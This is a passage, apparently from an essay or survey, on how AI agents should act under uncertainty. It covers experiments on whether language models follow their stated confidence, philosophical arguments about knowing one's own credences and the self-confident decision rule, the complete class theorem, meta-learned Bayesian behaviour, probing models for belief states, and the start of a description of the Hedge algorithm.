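Several other results suggest the same thing. The models that You and colleagues tested consulted the expert more when they were less confident, but barely responded to the expert's accuracy or the charges. Models also did better when part of the calculation was done for them and they were given the expected scores, their own earlier probability, or the threshold itself. In the experiment with penalties, a model had to work out the threshold from λ. But difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2 can surely work out λ/(1 + λ) when it reasons, yet only 12% of its choices at high penalties fitted its stated confidence. Another plausible cause is training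 on tests that reward guessing, which Kalai and colleagues blame for false answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models abstain. When Kumaran and colleagues first offered the option to abstain, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". That advice may have contributed to most of GPT-4o's abstentions. Their later instruction about thresholds worked on GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A model that doesn't respond to the stakes under one prompt may therefore do so under another, although picking the best of 20 prompts tends to exaggerate how responsive the model usually is.

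A model can look more coherent when it is asked for its confidence and its decision together rather than separately, because it can adjust the confidence to fit the decision. Kumaran and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-4o, whose token probabilities shifted once the prompt included a threshold. A researcher who compares the decision only with the confidence given alongside it would miss such a shift.

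Finally, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, used records of human decisions on loans, content moderation, driving and other matters to study when models hand a decision to someone else. The models' implicit thresholds for doing so varied widely, and neither size nor architecture predicted them, so an operator has to test the particular model she intends to use.

There is little evidence on whether the newest models act in line with their stated confidence. The most recent commercial models in the contract experiments were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the most recent in the diagnosis experiments was GPT-5. The comparison of 46 models includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it measures how often they consult, not whether they follow their stated confidence. None of these experiments tests whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon choose in line with the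 confidence they state.

### Training models to follow their own probabilities

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that changing the prompt helped mainly reasoning models, and they recommend training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tried this on six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, the model must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who has passed none of her first-year courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

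They built 200 cases of this kind from 20 datasets. For each case, they first asked models for the probability alone five times and averaged the answers. They then presented the same evidence with different costs and in eight forms, such as insurance, a bet or a choice between a sure payment and an uncertain one. Before training, when models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Introducing the costs also changed the stated probability by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain.

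Yamin and colleagues trained each model on examples that paired its own average probability with the decision that followed from it. They did not use the true outcomes, so the training aimed to make the model's decisions consistent with its probabilities, whether or not those probabilities were accurate. A model that gave a failing student a 2% chance of dropping out would learn to withhold support consistently.

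One version of the training taught models to give only a probability and a decision, and another taught them to write out the calculation first. When they wrote out the calculation, the three strongest models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases presented in familiar forms. The training also carried over well to new subjects. Without the calculation, five of the six models had errors on subjects absent from training that were within 0.03 of their errors on familiar subjects, and the sixth had lower errors on the new subjects.

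New forms of the problem were harder. When the training left out a whole class of them, such as bets and trades, models trained without the calculation still erred in 16% to 43% of cases in that class. Three models trained with the calculation did worse on such cases than they had before the training, when they were only asked to reason step by step. They seem to have partly learned how to handle particular descriptions of the payoffs. An agent that reads about payoffs in emails, contracts and error messages will often see descriptions that were not in its training.

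Sometimes nobody has stated the costs. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the cases and put an irrelevant sentence in their place. Untrained models asked for a direct answer correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11% to 43% of the time. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but a single model that had to both spot missing costs and decide made more mistakes in its decisions. The researchers also tested pairs of models, in which one checked whether the costs were complete and passed complete cases to another that only made decisions. Five of the six pairs got the whole procedure right 88% to 99% of the time, and each of those five beat the single model.

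You et al. used three methods to train three of their models to choose between answering and consulting. They used each model's confidence before training to calculate its regret, the expected score it lost by not choosing the better action. On new questions with charges in the same range as in training, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

The models' choices also became less consistent. You and colleagues put conditions in groups of three within which consulting had the same expected score, for example because a more accurate expert had a higher charge, and counted how often a model's choices differed within a group. This rose from between 5% and 10% of groups to between 11% and 31%. The increase is only weak evidence of worse decisions, because a model that consults on every question is perfectly consistent. A model that begins to respond to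 accuracy and charges can respond to one more than the other, and so choose differently when the expected score is the same. Still, an operator can't assume that a trained model has learned to compare expected scores. When charges were higher than any in training, regret increased in one of the three models.

### Applying the rule from outside

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program choose which answer to use. A study by You and colleagues tested this on 2,000 general-knowledge questions with eight small models and an expert, a larger model with a stated accuracy of 64%. The program compared the small model's calibrated stated confidence with the expected score from consulting the expert, then used the stored answer from whichever scored higher. Adding scores to the prompt had made the small models' answers worse, but the program could not do so because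 it chose between fixed answers. It earned between 0.180 and 0.273 more points per question than the small models did when they made the choice.

A simpler program did just as well using one number per model, the share of earlier questions the model had answered correctly, instead of the confidence in each answer. Its gains ranged from 0.185 to 0.276 points. One reason it did as well is that the stated confidence carried little information. For example, Gemma-4-E4B's calibrated confidence was 0.516 on every question.

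The test's design also favoured the simple program. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the charges were so large that the same choice was best at any level of confidence. In the other 11, confidence could have changed which choice was best if it had separated easy questions from hard ones.

An average isn't enough when good choices depend on telling cases apart. In the file example, a program that used only the average probability of 0.97 would never delete anything, even if most of the files were worth deleting.

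## Can an agent choose well if it is unsure of its own credences?

The expected utility rule ranks an agent's options by the credences the agent has, whether or not the agent knows what they are. The agent doesn't have to read a number first, as a program does when it compares a model's confidence with a threshold. An agent whose credence that a backup exists is 0.97 should leave the files alone even if it believes that its credence is 0.995.

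Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (*Mind*, 2024), point out that a decision theory limited to agents who are certain of their credences, utilities and options would cover no decision that an ordinary person has ever made. But they also argue that the ordinary decision rule leads agents without this certainty into bad choices, and they propose a different one. How widely the problem applies depends on whether an agent can always find out its own credences by reflection.

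### Williamson's argument

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson called a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, the agent is in a position to know that it does. Being in pain, feeling cold and believing something are natural candidates. Williamson argued that only trivial conditions are luminous, such as those that always hold. His main example is someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, but the argument applies to anything that changes gradually, including a credence.

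Suppose an agent watches a backup disk develop small faults. Over 20,000 seconds, its credence that the files have a backup falls steadily from 0.999 to 0.979, a millionth every second. Call its credence high if it is at least 0.99. The agent attends as carefully as it can to how confident it is, but it can't detect a change of a millionth. The argument then has five premises:

1. If the agent's credence is high, the agent is in a position to know that it is. (This is the claim that high credence is luminous.)
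2. If the agent is in a position to know this, it does know it, because it is doing everything it can to find out.
3. If the agent knows at one second that its credence is high, its credence is still high at the next second.
4. At the start, its credence is high.
5. At the end, its credence is not high.

The agent's credence is high at the start, by the fourth premise. The first two premises imply that the agent knows this, and the third then implies that its credence is still high one second later. Repeating these steps 20,000 times implies that its credence is still high at the end, which contradicts the fifth premise. The last two premises are part of the story and the second seems safe, so Williamson rejects the first. The credence in this example reaches exactly 0.99 after 9,000 seconds. It is high at that moment, but the agent can't know that it is.

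Only the third premise needs support. Williamson derives it from the idea that knowledge must be safe from error, meaning that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it in a similar case. At 9,001 seconds the agent's credence is just below 0.99, and the agent can't distinguish that moment from the one before.

### Berker's objection

Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that safety, on its most plausible reading, requires only that the agent have no false beliefs in similar cases. If the agent's credence stops being high at 9,001 seconds, and the agent stops believing that it is high at the same moment, then it has no false belief at that moment. Its belief one second earlier can therefore be safe. To rule this out, Williamson has to assume that an agent's beliefs about its own state can lag behind that state, however carefully it reflects. People who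 think that feeling cold is luminous usually deny this. They hold that, for someone who has reflected fully, feeling cold consists partly in believing that one feels cold, or is tied to that belief just as closely.

Williamson himself uses degrees of confidence to defend the third premise. At 9,001 seconds, the agent is almost as confident that its credence is high as it was a second earlier, but its credence is no longer high. He infers that its earlier confidence had no reliable basis. Berker answers with an imaginary creature whose feeling of cold falls over a morning from +50 to −50 units, which he calls freezons. Its confidence that it feels cold falls in step, from 1 to 0. It counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons and as believing that it feels cold above 0.8 confidence, so the feeling and the belief end together. Its beliefs about the feeling seem as reliable as they could be, yet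 by Williamson's standard, just before the feeling ends, it would not know that it feels cold. Berker compares this to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot, which we can rely on even though no real light changes colour instantaneously.

This is a good reply to the claim that no possible creature could have luminous feelings, but it doesn't show that any actual agent is like Berker's creature. *The Fragile Estate* (Srinivasan 2013) defends Williamson's argument and treats the issue as largely empirical. Her essay *Are We Luminous?* notes that critics usually attack the third premise. One critic's paper, *Anti-luminosity*, rejects Williamson's argument but offers a different refutation of the claim that we always know whether we feel cold. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo 2025) assesses the arguments as they apply to beliefs, which have long been considered a clear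 case of luminous states.

It is harder to defend the claim that exact credences are luminous than the same claim about beliefs or feelings. As Isaacs and Levinstein remark, nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Berker's objection also needs a tight connection between a state and the agent's beliefs about it, and we have no reason to expect one in a language model whose stated confidence conflicts with its choices. *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* extends Williamson's argument to probabilities, including probabilities of probabilities. But the problem for decision theory arises whenever an agent is unsure of its credences, whether or not any such general argument succeeds.

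An agent can also be unsure of its utilities and options. In one of Isaacs and Levinstein's examples, someone who believes that he wants to lose weight more than he wants a snack may be surprised to find himself eating another cookie. In another, John bends down to pick up $100 from the pavement, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital. He thought picking up the money was one of his options, but it wasn't. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, finds a conflict in the usual ways of describing options. An option should include nothing the agent is unsure of, but the options should be detailed enough to distinguish every act the agent could perform.

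### Bets that are bound to lose

Isaacs and Levinstein call an agent's credences, utilities and available acts its decision situation. They propose Anti-Futility, the principle that a rational agent won't choose A over B if, given its actual decision situation, A must turn out worse than B.

Suppose Jane's credence that it will rain is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. The bet is worth 50 cents on average, so she takes it, and it rains. Jane was unlucky but did nothing wrong, because she could have won with the same credences.

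Now suppose that Jane is only 50% sure that her credence in rain is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if her credence is anything else and loses $1 if it is 1/2. By her own credences, this bet is also worth 50 cents, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. But her credence in rain is in fact 1/2, so she loses in every world where she has the credences that made the bet look good. The usual dominance principle doesn't forbid the bet, because it applies across all the states Jane thinks possible, and she wins in those where her credence isn't 1/2.

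Someone could reply that Jane's credence is just another fact she doesn't know, and that losing a bet through ignorance isn't irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that the weather can vary while her decision situation stays the same, but her credence can't, because it is part of that situation. The facts that make the second bet look good also guarantee that she loses it. This difference is real but may not be decisive, because an agent that bets on a false mathematical claim is also bound to lose, and a real agent, which can't check every calculation, will sometimes make such bets sensibly.

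### The self-confident rule

To satisfy Anti-Futility, an agent has to ignore every possibility in which its decision situation is other than it actually is. The ordinary rule weights the utility of an act a in each possible world v by c(v), the agent's actual credence in that world. Isaacs and Levinstein's self-confident rule replaces c(v) with a conditional credence, and selects the available act with the highest value of

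Σ c(v | D = d)·u(a, v)

Here u(a, v) is the utility of the act in world v, d is the agent's actual decision situation, and D = d is the proposition that the agent is in that situation. The agent doesn't have to know what d is, because any decision rule selects an act based on the agent's actual credences, utilities and options, whether or not the agent knows what they are. Conditional on Jane's actual situation, the probability that her credence in rain is 1/2 equals 1, so under the self-confident rule she refuses the second bet.

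The two rules agree about anything independent of the agent's decision situation, but they can disagree about ordinary matters when the agent's own state is evidence about them. Suppose reading some logs puts an agent into one of two states, "high" or "low". In either state, its credence that a backup exists is 0.998 conditional on being in the high state and 0.95 conditional on being in the low one. The agent is 80% confident that it is in the state it is actually in.

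| Actual state | Credence in a backup | Ordinary rule | Credence given the actual state | Self-confident rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9884 | Hold | 0.998 | Delete |
| Low | 0.9596 | Hold | 0.95 | Hold |

In the high state, the agent's doubt about itself lowers its credence below the threshold of 0.99, so under the ordinary rule it doesn't delete the files and gains nothing. Under the self-confident rule it deletes them, with an expected gain of 0.8 if the 0.998 is accurate. But if only 97% of files have a backup when the agent is in the high state, each deletion loses 2 units on average. The self-confident rule therefore helps when the agent doesn't know which state it is in, but not when it is wrong about what that state indicates.

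### Two bets against Jane

An ordinary expected utility maximiser can also lose no matter what its decision situation is. In Isaacs and Levinstein's main example, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she considers the two equally likely. Someone offers her two bets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low. The second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

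| | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's credences if high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jane's credences if low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Result under the ordinary rule | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| Result under the self-confident rule | −25¢ | +75¢ | +75¢ | −25¢ |

If Jane's credence is high, she gives the first bet a 0.3 chance of winning, which makes it worth 30 cents, and the second a 0.2 chance. She buys only the first and loses 25 cents, because that bet pays only if her credence is low. If her credence is low, she buys only the second and again loses 25 cents, because that bet pays only if her credence is high.

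Under the self-confident rule, she makes the opposite choices. If her credence is high, then conditional on her actual situation, the first bet has no chance of winning and the second has a chance of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so she buys the second. If her credence is low, she buys the first for the same reason. She can still lose 25 cents, but she can also gain 75.

In the usual Dutch book, an agent buys a fixed set of bets that loses in every world. Jane loses because the bet that looks good to her changes with her credence, even though her credences obey the laws of probability at each world and neither bet loses in every world. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a fixed-option Dutch book, since she has the same options in every world. A self-confident agent is safe from such books because it buys only what has a non-negative expected value given its actual situation, so in at least one world compatible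 with that situation it does not lose.

The trap also depends on Jane learning nothing from her own behaviour. If she noticed she was about to buy the first bet, and knew she would buy it only if her credence were high, she would know that the bet could not pay out. Isaacs and Levinstein cite the novelist E. M. Forster's remark that people find out what they think by seeing what they say. An agent that could inspect its proposed act before acting could sometimes avoid the trap in the same way.

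### When an agent can trust its own credences

Jane is vulnerable because she doesn't trust her own credences. When her credence in rain is 0.4, she thinks the probability of rain would still be 0.4 even if her credence were 0.6. Isaacs and Levinstein generalise this to an agent's expectation of some quantity X, such as the inches of rain in the next ten years. Suppose that, conditional on its expectation of X being at least x, the agent's expectation of X is still below x. If this is so at even one possible world, an ordinary expected utility maximiser is open to a fixed-option Dutch book. For example, an agent would meet this condition if it thought there was a 97% chance of a backup, supposing it was at least 99% confident of one.

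Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when an agent should defer to a set of probabilities in making decisions. The probabilities may belong to another person, an objective source or the agent at a later time. The difficult cases involve "modest" sources, which are unsure what their own probabilities are. One proposal, a form of the reflection principle, is that the agent should adopt a source's probabilities on the supposition that the source has them. This is impossible with a modest source. The source may give a probability of only 0.7 to the claim that it has these very probabilities, but an agent who supposes that it has them must give that claim a probability of 1.

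A weaker proposal, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities that the source would have if it learned what its own probabilities were. This is necessary for deference, but Dorst and colleagues show that it isn't enough. Suppose there are two possible worlds, a and b. In world a, the source gives world b a probability of 0.8, and in world b, it gives world a the same probability. If you and the source both learned its probabilities, you would both know which world was actual, so New Reflection holds. But until the source learns them, it always gives the wrong world the higher probability. If you let it choose between bets on the two worlds at even odds, you are certain to lose.

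Their own condition, Total Trust, avoids both problems. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the source's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is your own expectation. They prove that you satisfy this condition exactly when, for every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the source choose as by choosing yourself. With a broad enough set of accuracy measures, it is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than yours, unless you already know that they agree.

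The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. In one of their examples there are three worlds, to which you give probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and the source has three possible sets of probabilities. You trust the source about the probability of every proposition, on any supposition. But an act worth 29, −3 and −13 in the three worlds has a positive expected value under each of the source's possible sets, while under yours its expected value is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26. If you let the source choose, it will accept the act, even though you expect a loss.

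An agent can have a form of self-trust without knowing its own probabilities exactly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a theorem about logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and revise them as they compute. In the long run, conditional on its later probability for a claim being above p, such an algorithm gives the claim a probability of at least about p. The condition "above p" has to phase in gradually over a short interval, since the theorem is false with a sharp cutoff. The theorem is about trust in later credences, though, so it doesn't help an agent like Jane, who is unsure of her present ones.

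### Hal and his designer

Isaacs and Levinstein's main argument for the self-confident rule applies Good's theorem without requiring the agent to learn anything. The theorem's calculation compares only two sets of credences to choose with, although people usually take it to compare choosing now with choosing after learning something. The agent's possible decision situations exclude one another, and exactly one of them is actual. By its own credences, then, the agent should expect to do at least as well choosing with those credences conditional on its true situation as choosing with its unconditional credences.

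They illustrate this with Hal, a robot servant. His designer can give him credences, utilities, options and any function from these to acts, but she lacks the materials to make him certain what they are. She can still choose a self-confident function, which gives Hal "the benefits of the self-knowledge" that she can't give him directly. His act then depends on a fact he never learns, just as the earlier command deletes a file only if an identical copy is on the backup disk.

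If that is allowed, why shouldn't Hal also act as if he were certain of his height, or of every fact about the world? Isaacs and Levinstein don't object in principle. They reply that a decision rule already takes an agent's credences, utilities and options as inputs, but not its height. A designer who could make a robot's acts depend on its height might have good reason to do so. Which facts a rule may use therefore depends on what the designer can connect to the robot's choices, and this makes the proposal look more like engineering than advice.

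They also admit that Good's theorem can fail when an agent's acts are evidence about the state of the world. They would still use the conditional credences in these cases, because an agent should expect its credences conditional on a truth to be at least as accurate as its current ones.

### "My credence, whatever it is"

Isaacs and Levinstein note a further limit in a footnote citing Dorst and colleagues. Good's theorem is about a particular credence function, specified by its values. It shows that Jane's high credences favour using those same high credences conditional on her true situation. But under the self-confident rule, Jane uses whichever credences she actually has, so if her credence is low, she uses her low credences conditional on their being low.

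On the supposition that Jane's credence is low, her high credences give rain a probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, while her low credences give it 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Because these probabilities differ, she violates New Reflection as well as Total Trust.

For example, suppose someone offers Jane a free contract. She loses $1 if it stays dry and her credence is low, and gains $1 otherwise. Under the ordinary rule, she accepts whether her credence is high or low. Under the self-confident rule, she accepts if her credence is high, because she is then certain to gain. If her credence is low, she refuses, because she has only a 0.4 chance of gaining.

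| Policy | Average result by her high credences | Average result by her low credences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 60¢ | 40¢ |
| Self-confident rule | 50¢ | 50¢ |

If her credence is high, Jane expects the ordinary rule to be the better policy. This does not conflict with Good's theorem, because accepting the contract would still be best by her high credences after she learned that her credence was low. She objects to choosing by her low credences. Which policy is in fact better depends on how likely rain is when her credence is low. At 60%, refusing the contract forgoes an average of 20 cents, and at 40% it saves the same amount.

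So Hal's designer can't rely on the theorem alone. She should also ask whether New Reflection holds for Hal, meaning that for each situation he might be in, her probabilities given that situation match his probabilities given the same situation. If it holds, choosing with the self-confident function gives the choice she would want in every situation, and no other policy based on Hal's situation can do better by her own probabilities. The ordinary rule needs more than New Reflection to guarantee this, as shown by the source that always favours the wrong world, which would always bet on the right world if it chose with its conditional probabilities. This is the best argument for Isaacs and Levinstein's rule, but it depends on the designer's evidence about Hal, not on Hal's opinion of himself.

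### Guidance and the nickel

An agent may be unable to follow the self-confident rule knowingly, or to explain afterwards why it acted as it did. The philosopher Frank Jackson held that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind", and Isaacs and Levinstein consider this the most obvious objection to their proposal. They reply that the ordinary rule doesn't meet Jackson's standard either. Suppose an agent has a high credence in rain but no idea what that credence is. It should accept a bet on rain at even odds, but it can't work this out from the ordinary rule. They compare every agent that is uncertain of its decision situation to a sleepwalker, and suggest that such an agent may as well be one that takes winning bets.

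The self-confident rule is sometimes easier to follow. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly confident that he isn't one, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. He isn't sure whether he wants psychopaths dead or alive. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, he should press the button if he wants them dead, so he can't tell what to do. Under the self-confident version, he can reason by cases. If he wants them dead, that preference means he is probably a psychopath, so he shouldn't press. If he wants them alive, he shouldn't press either.

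Reasoning by cases works for Paul because both cases lead to the same act. It doesn't help Jane, who should buy one bet if her credence is high and the other if it is low. An agent with rough self-knowledge can also follow the ordinary rule better than the comparison with sleepwalkers suggests. If it knows only that its credence in a backup is between 0.96 and 0.98, it can still work out that it should hold. It can follow the self-confident rule in the same way when the facts are independent of its own state. But rough self-knowledge isn't enough if the choice depends on the agent's exact credence.

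The rule's strangest consequence is that an agent who follows it will stake her life for a nickel on a correct description of her own decision situation, however much she doubts that description. She may expect to die and, as Isaacs and Levinstein put it, curse the madness that made her take the bet. They accept this result because the agent can't lose, since she treats a doubtful proposition as certain only when it is true.

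This defence assumes that whatever carries out the rule never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent's survival is worth $10 million, and a fault makes it accept a false bet of this kind once in a million offers. Each offer then loses $10 on average, against a gain of at most five cents. The fault would have to occur less than once in 200 million offers for the policy to make money on average. A designer may therefore accept the rule as the right standard for judging choices and still limit what an agent can stake on facts about itself.

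### Doubts that make no difference to a bet

An agent like this may not be possible. On some views, an agent's credences are just the numbers that best represent its preferences. On those views, an agent that will stake anything on a proposition is certain of it, so the agent that bets her life for a nickel would have no doubt about herself to overcome. This objection can't be dismissed as peculiar to those views, because a credence, as defined at the start, also guides what an agent does.

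Isaacs and Levinstein dispute the ordinary rule, and they reply that these views assume it. They prove their own representation theorem, based on a theorem by James Joyce. It uses two rankings of propositions at each possible world, one by how likely the agent considers them and one by how much the agent prefers them. The likelihood ranking can allow for doubt about the agent's decision situation, but the preference ranking has to treat every situation except the actual one as impossible. The agent's doubts therefore appear in the likelihood ranking even though they never affect a bet about its own situation.

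The theorem describes a real agent only if something other than the agent's bets fixes the first ranking. That is plausible for a program that stores its probabilities explicitly. Isaacs and Levinstein mention reinforcement learning, in which a system may represent expected rewards and probabilities as numbers. It is less clear for a language model, since Keeling and Street found the evidence inconclusive on whether such models have credences.

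The proposal is still partly relevant even if credences are only a way of describing preferences, because an agent's options are more than a way of describing its preferences. Suppose an agent believes that it can only delete some files or hold off. In fact, it can also run a restore command, which is available only on systems that keep a copy of everything, so deleting is safe if the command is available. A self-confident agent would delete the files, even though it doesn't know that it has the command.

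## Can an agent choose well with no readable confidence at all?

An agent that follows the self-confident rule has credences even if it can't report them, and different credences would lead it to different choices. Other agents have only a policy, a mapping from what they observe to what they do. For example, an agent might delete a file whenever the backup log contains a success line and hold off whenever the line is garbled. Nobody could find out how confident this agent is that the file was backed up, because it goes from the log to the action without computing a probability.

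An agent that acts on its credence and an agent with a fixed policy can behave identically until the stakes change. If a lost file becomes only 9 times as bad as a missed deletion, the threshold falls to 0.9, and an agent with a credence of 0.97 should start deleting. The agent with a fixed policy will still hold back in the same cases as before. Psychologists use a similar test on people, called Bayesian transfer, which Maloney and Mamassian (2009) discuss in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* explains that the test can show whether people's choices depend on separate prior beliefs, evidence and payoffs. *Are we really Bayesian?* reports that people transfer such knowledge less well than an ideal reasoner would.

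### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved results that connect policies to probabilities. Suppose a success line appears in 90% of cases where a backup exists and in 5% of cases where none does. With the usual utilities, an agent that doesn't randomise has four possible policies:

| Policy | Average utility if there is a backup | Average utility if there is none |
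|---|---|---|
| Never delete | 0 | 0 |
| Delete after a success line | 0.9 | −4.95 |
| Delete after a garbled line | 0.1 | −94.05 |
| Always delete | 1 | −99 |

Deleting after a success line dominates deleting after a garbled line, because it does better in both states. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it. It is Bayes if it has the highest expected utility under some prior, which assigns probabilities to the states before the agent sees the log. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016), when there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible policy is Bayes, and every policy that is Bayes under a prior that gives every state a positive probability is admissible.

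In the example, never deleting is best if the prior probability of a backup is below about 0.846, deleting only after a success line is best from there up to about 0.9989, and always deleting is best above that. Deleting only after a garbled line is never best. So an agent that deletes only after a success line chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser with a prior of 0.9 would, without computing a probability.

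A diagram shows why the theorem holds. It plots each policy as a point, with its average utility in one state on the horizontal axis and in the other state on the vertical axis. An agent can reach any point between policies by choosing between them at random, so the available points fill a polygon. The admissible ones lie on its upper right edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole polygon lies on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and these weights, scaled to sum to 1, are the prior.

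*Complete Class* presents the theorem as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known arguments. The theorem does have the advantage of starting from how well policies do in each state. But as Thornley pointed out, it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Its standard, admissibility, is also low. Always deleting is admissible too, because it would be best for an agent that was almost certain from the start that a backup existed. If only 97% of files have a backup, that policy loses 2 units per file. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) also call admissibility a weak criterion in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*.

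The policy doesn't determine the prior either, because it fits different pairs of prior and utilities, as in the as-if objection to representation theorems. If losing a file were ten times as bad, for example, deleting after a success line would be best for priors between about 0.982 and 0.9999.

The theorem also holds only under certain conditions. If the unknown state can be any real number, some admissible policies are not best under any ordinary prior. Duanmu and colleagues restore the link between being admissible and being best under some prior by allowing priors that give some states an infinitesimal probability, above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Conversely, a policy can be best under its prior and still be dominated if that prior rules out a possible state. An agent that violates Cromwell's rule by giving a failing disk zero probability will be indifferent to a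 precaution that has no downside and helps only when the disk is failing.

### Training an agent to act like a Bayesian

The complete class theorem doesn't explain how an agent would find a policy with a sensible prior. One way is to train the agent on many related tasks. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained why this can produce an agent that behaves as if it had a probabilistic model.

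A trainer could simulate many backup disks, drawing each disk's reliability uniformly from 0 to 1. A neural network is given the record of a disk's past backups and outputs a probability that the next one will succeed, which the trainer penalises with a strictly proper scoring rule. Among simulated disks with eight successes in nine nights, the tenth backup succeeds 9/11 of the time, or about 82%, so a network that minimises its average penalty must output 9/11 after such a record. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the prior is the distribution from which the trainer drew the reliabilities, but nobody programmed the rule into the network.

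Training can also reward choices directly, in which case the agent may never form a probability. In this example, the Bayesian rule is to delete when the chance that the latest backup succeeded is above 0.99. After s successes and f failures, that chance is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is above 0.99 exactly when s is greater than 99f + 98. An agent can make exactly the same choices with a running tally that starts at −98, adds 1 for each success, and subtracts 99 for each failure. It deletes when the tally is above zero.

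Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which an agent repeatedly chose between two sources of reward. They picked tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and the researchers could map the networks' internal states onto the statistics that an optimal agent would keep. But untrained networks often scored about as well when their internal states were compared in the same way. A random network can preserve enough of its input for a flexible decoder to reconstruct the right statistics, so decoding them from a trained network doesn't prove that it learned to compute them.

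The network learns its prior from the simulated disks, so it will be overconfident about the real ones if they are less reliable. The training also determines how the network handles risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that the standard method produces agents that optimize only for average reward and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. It changes the training to make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge.

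### Looking for probabilities inside language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether large language models compute such probabilities when a prompt contains a new pattern. They used 40 hidden Markov models, which are small simulated machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. Someone who knows how a machine works can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state from the letters so far. The researchers designed 30 of the machines themselves, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

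Researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters and fitted linear probes to their activations near the end of the sequences. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct probabilities for the next letter. When the researchers shuffled those probabilities among the positions, the probes explained almost none of the variation. For two of the four families of machine, the activations also contained information about the hidden state that was not in the correct next-letter probabilities.

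To test whether the models use this information, Balcells and colleagues altered the activations at the last ten positions to encode different probabilities for the hidden states. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new probabilities. Encoding an unrelated belief didn't produce the same shift. This is good evidence that something like a credence can guide a language model's predictions without the model reporting it.

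Probing is still far from being able to show how confident an agent is in a backup. The researchers fitted each probe to the correct probabilities, which they could calculate because they knew the machine. Nobody has those probabilities for a user's files. They also selected machines with fairly predictable output, and sequences with only short-range patterns gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four representative machines. It is unclear whether the extra information about hidden states affects predictions beyond the next letter.

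Two other studies suggest that the result isn't limited to these machines but won't hold everywhere. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text governed by a hidden variable with eight states, and decoded from the model a noisier version of an ideal observer's probabilities. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal (2025) also tested networks on problems with known answers, and found that whether they can carry out Bayesian computations depends on the task and the architecture.

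### The Hedge algorithm

An agent can also learn from outcomes with no model of the world at all. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm, from 1997, works as follows:

1. Give each of N options a weight of 1.
2. Choose an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Find out the loss that each option would have brought this round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, and return to step 2.

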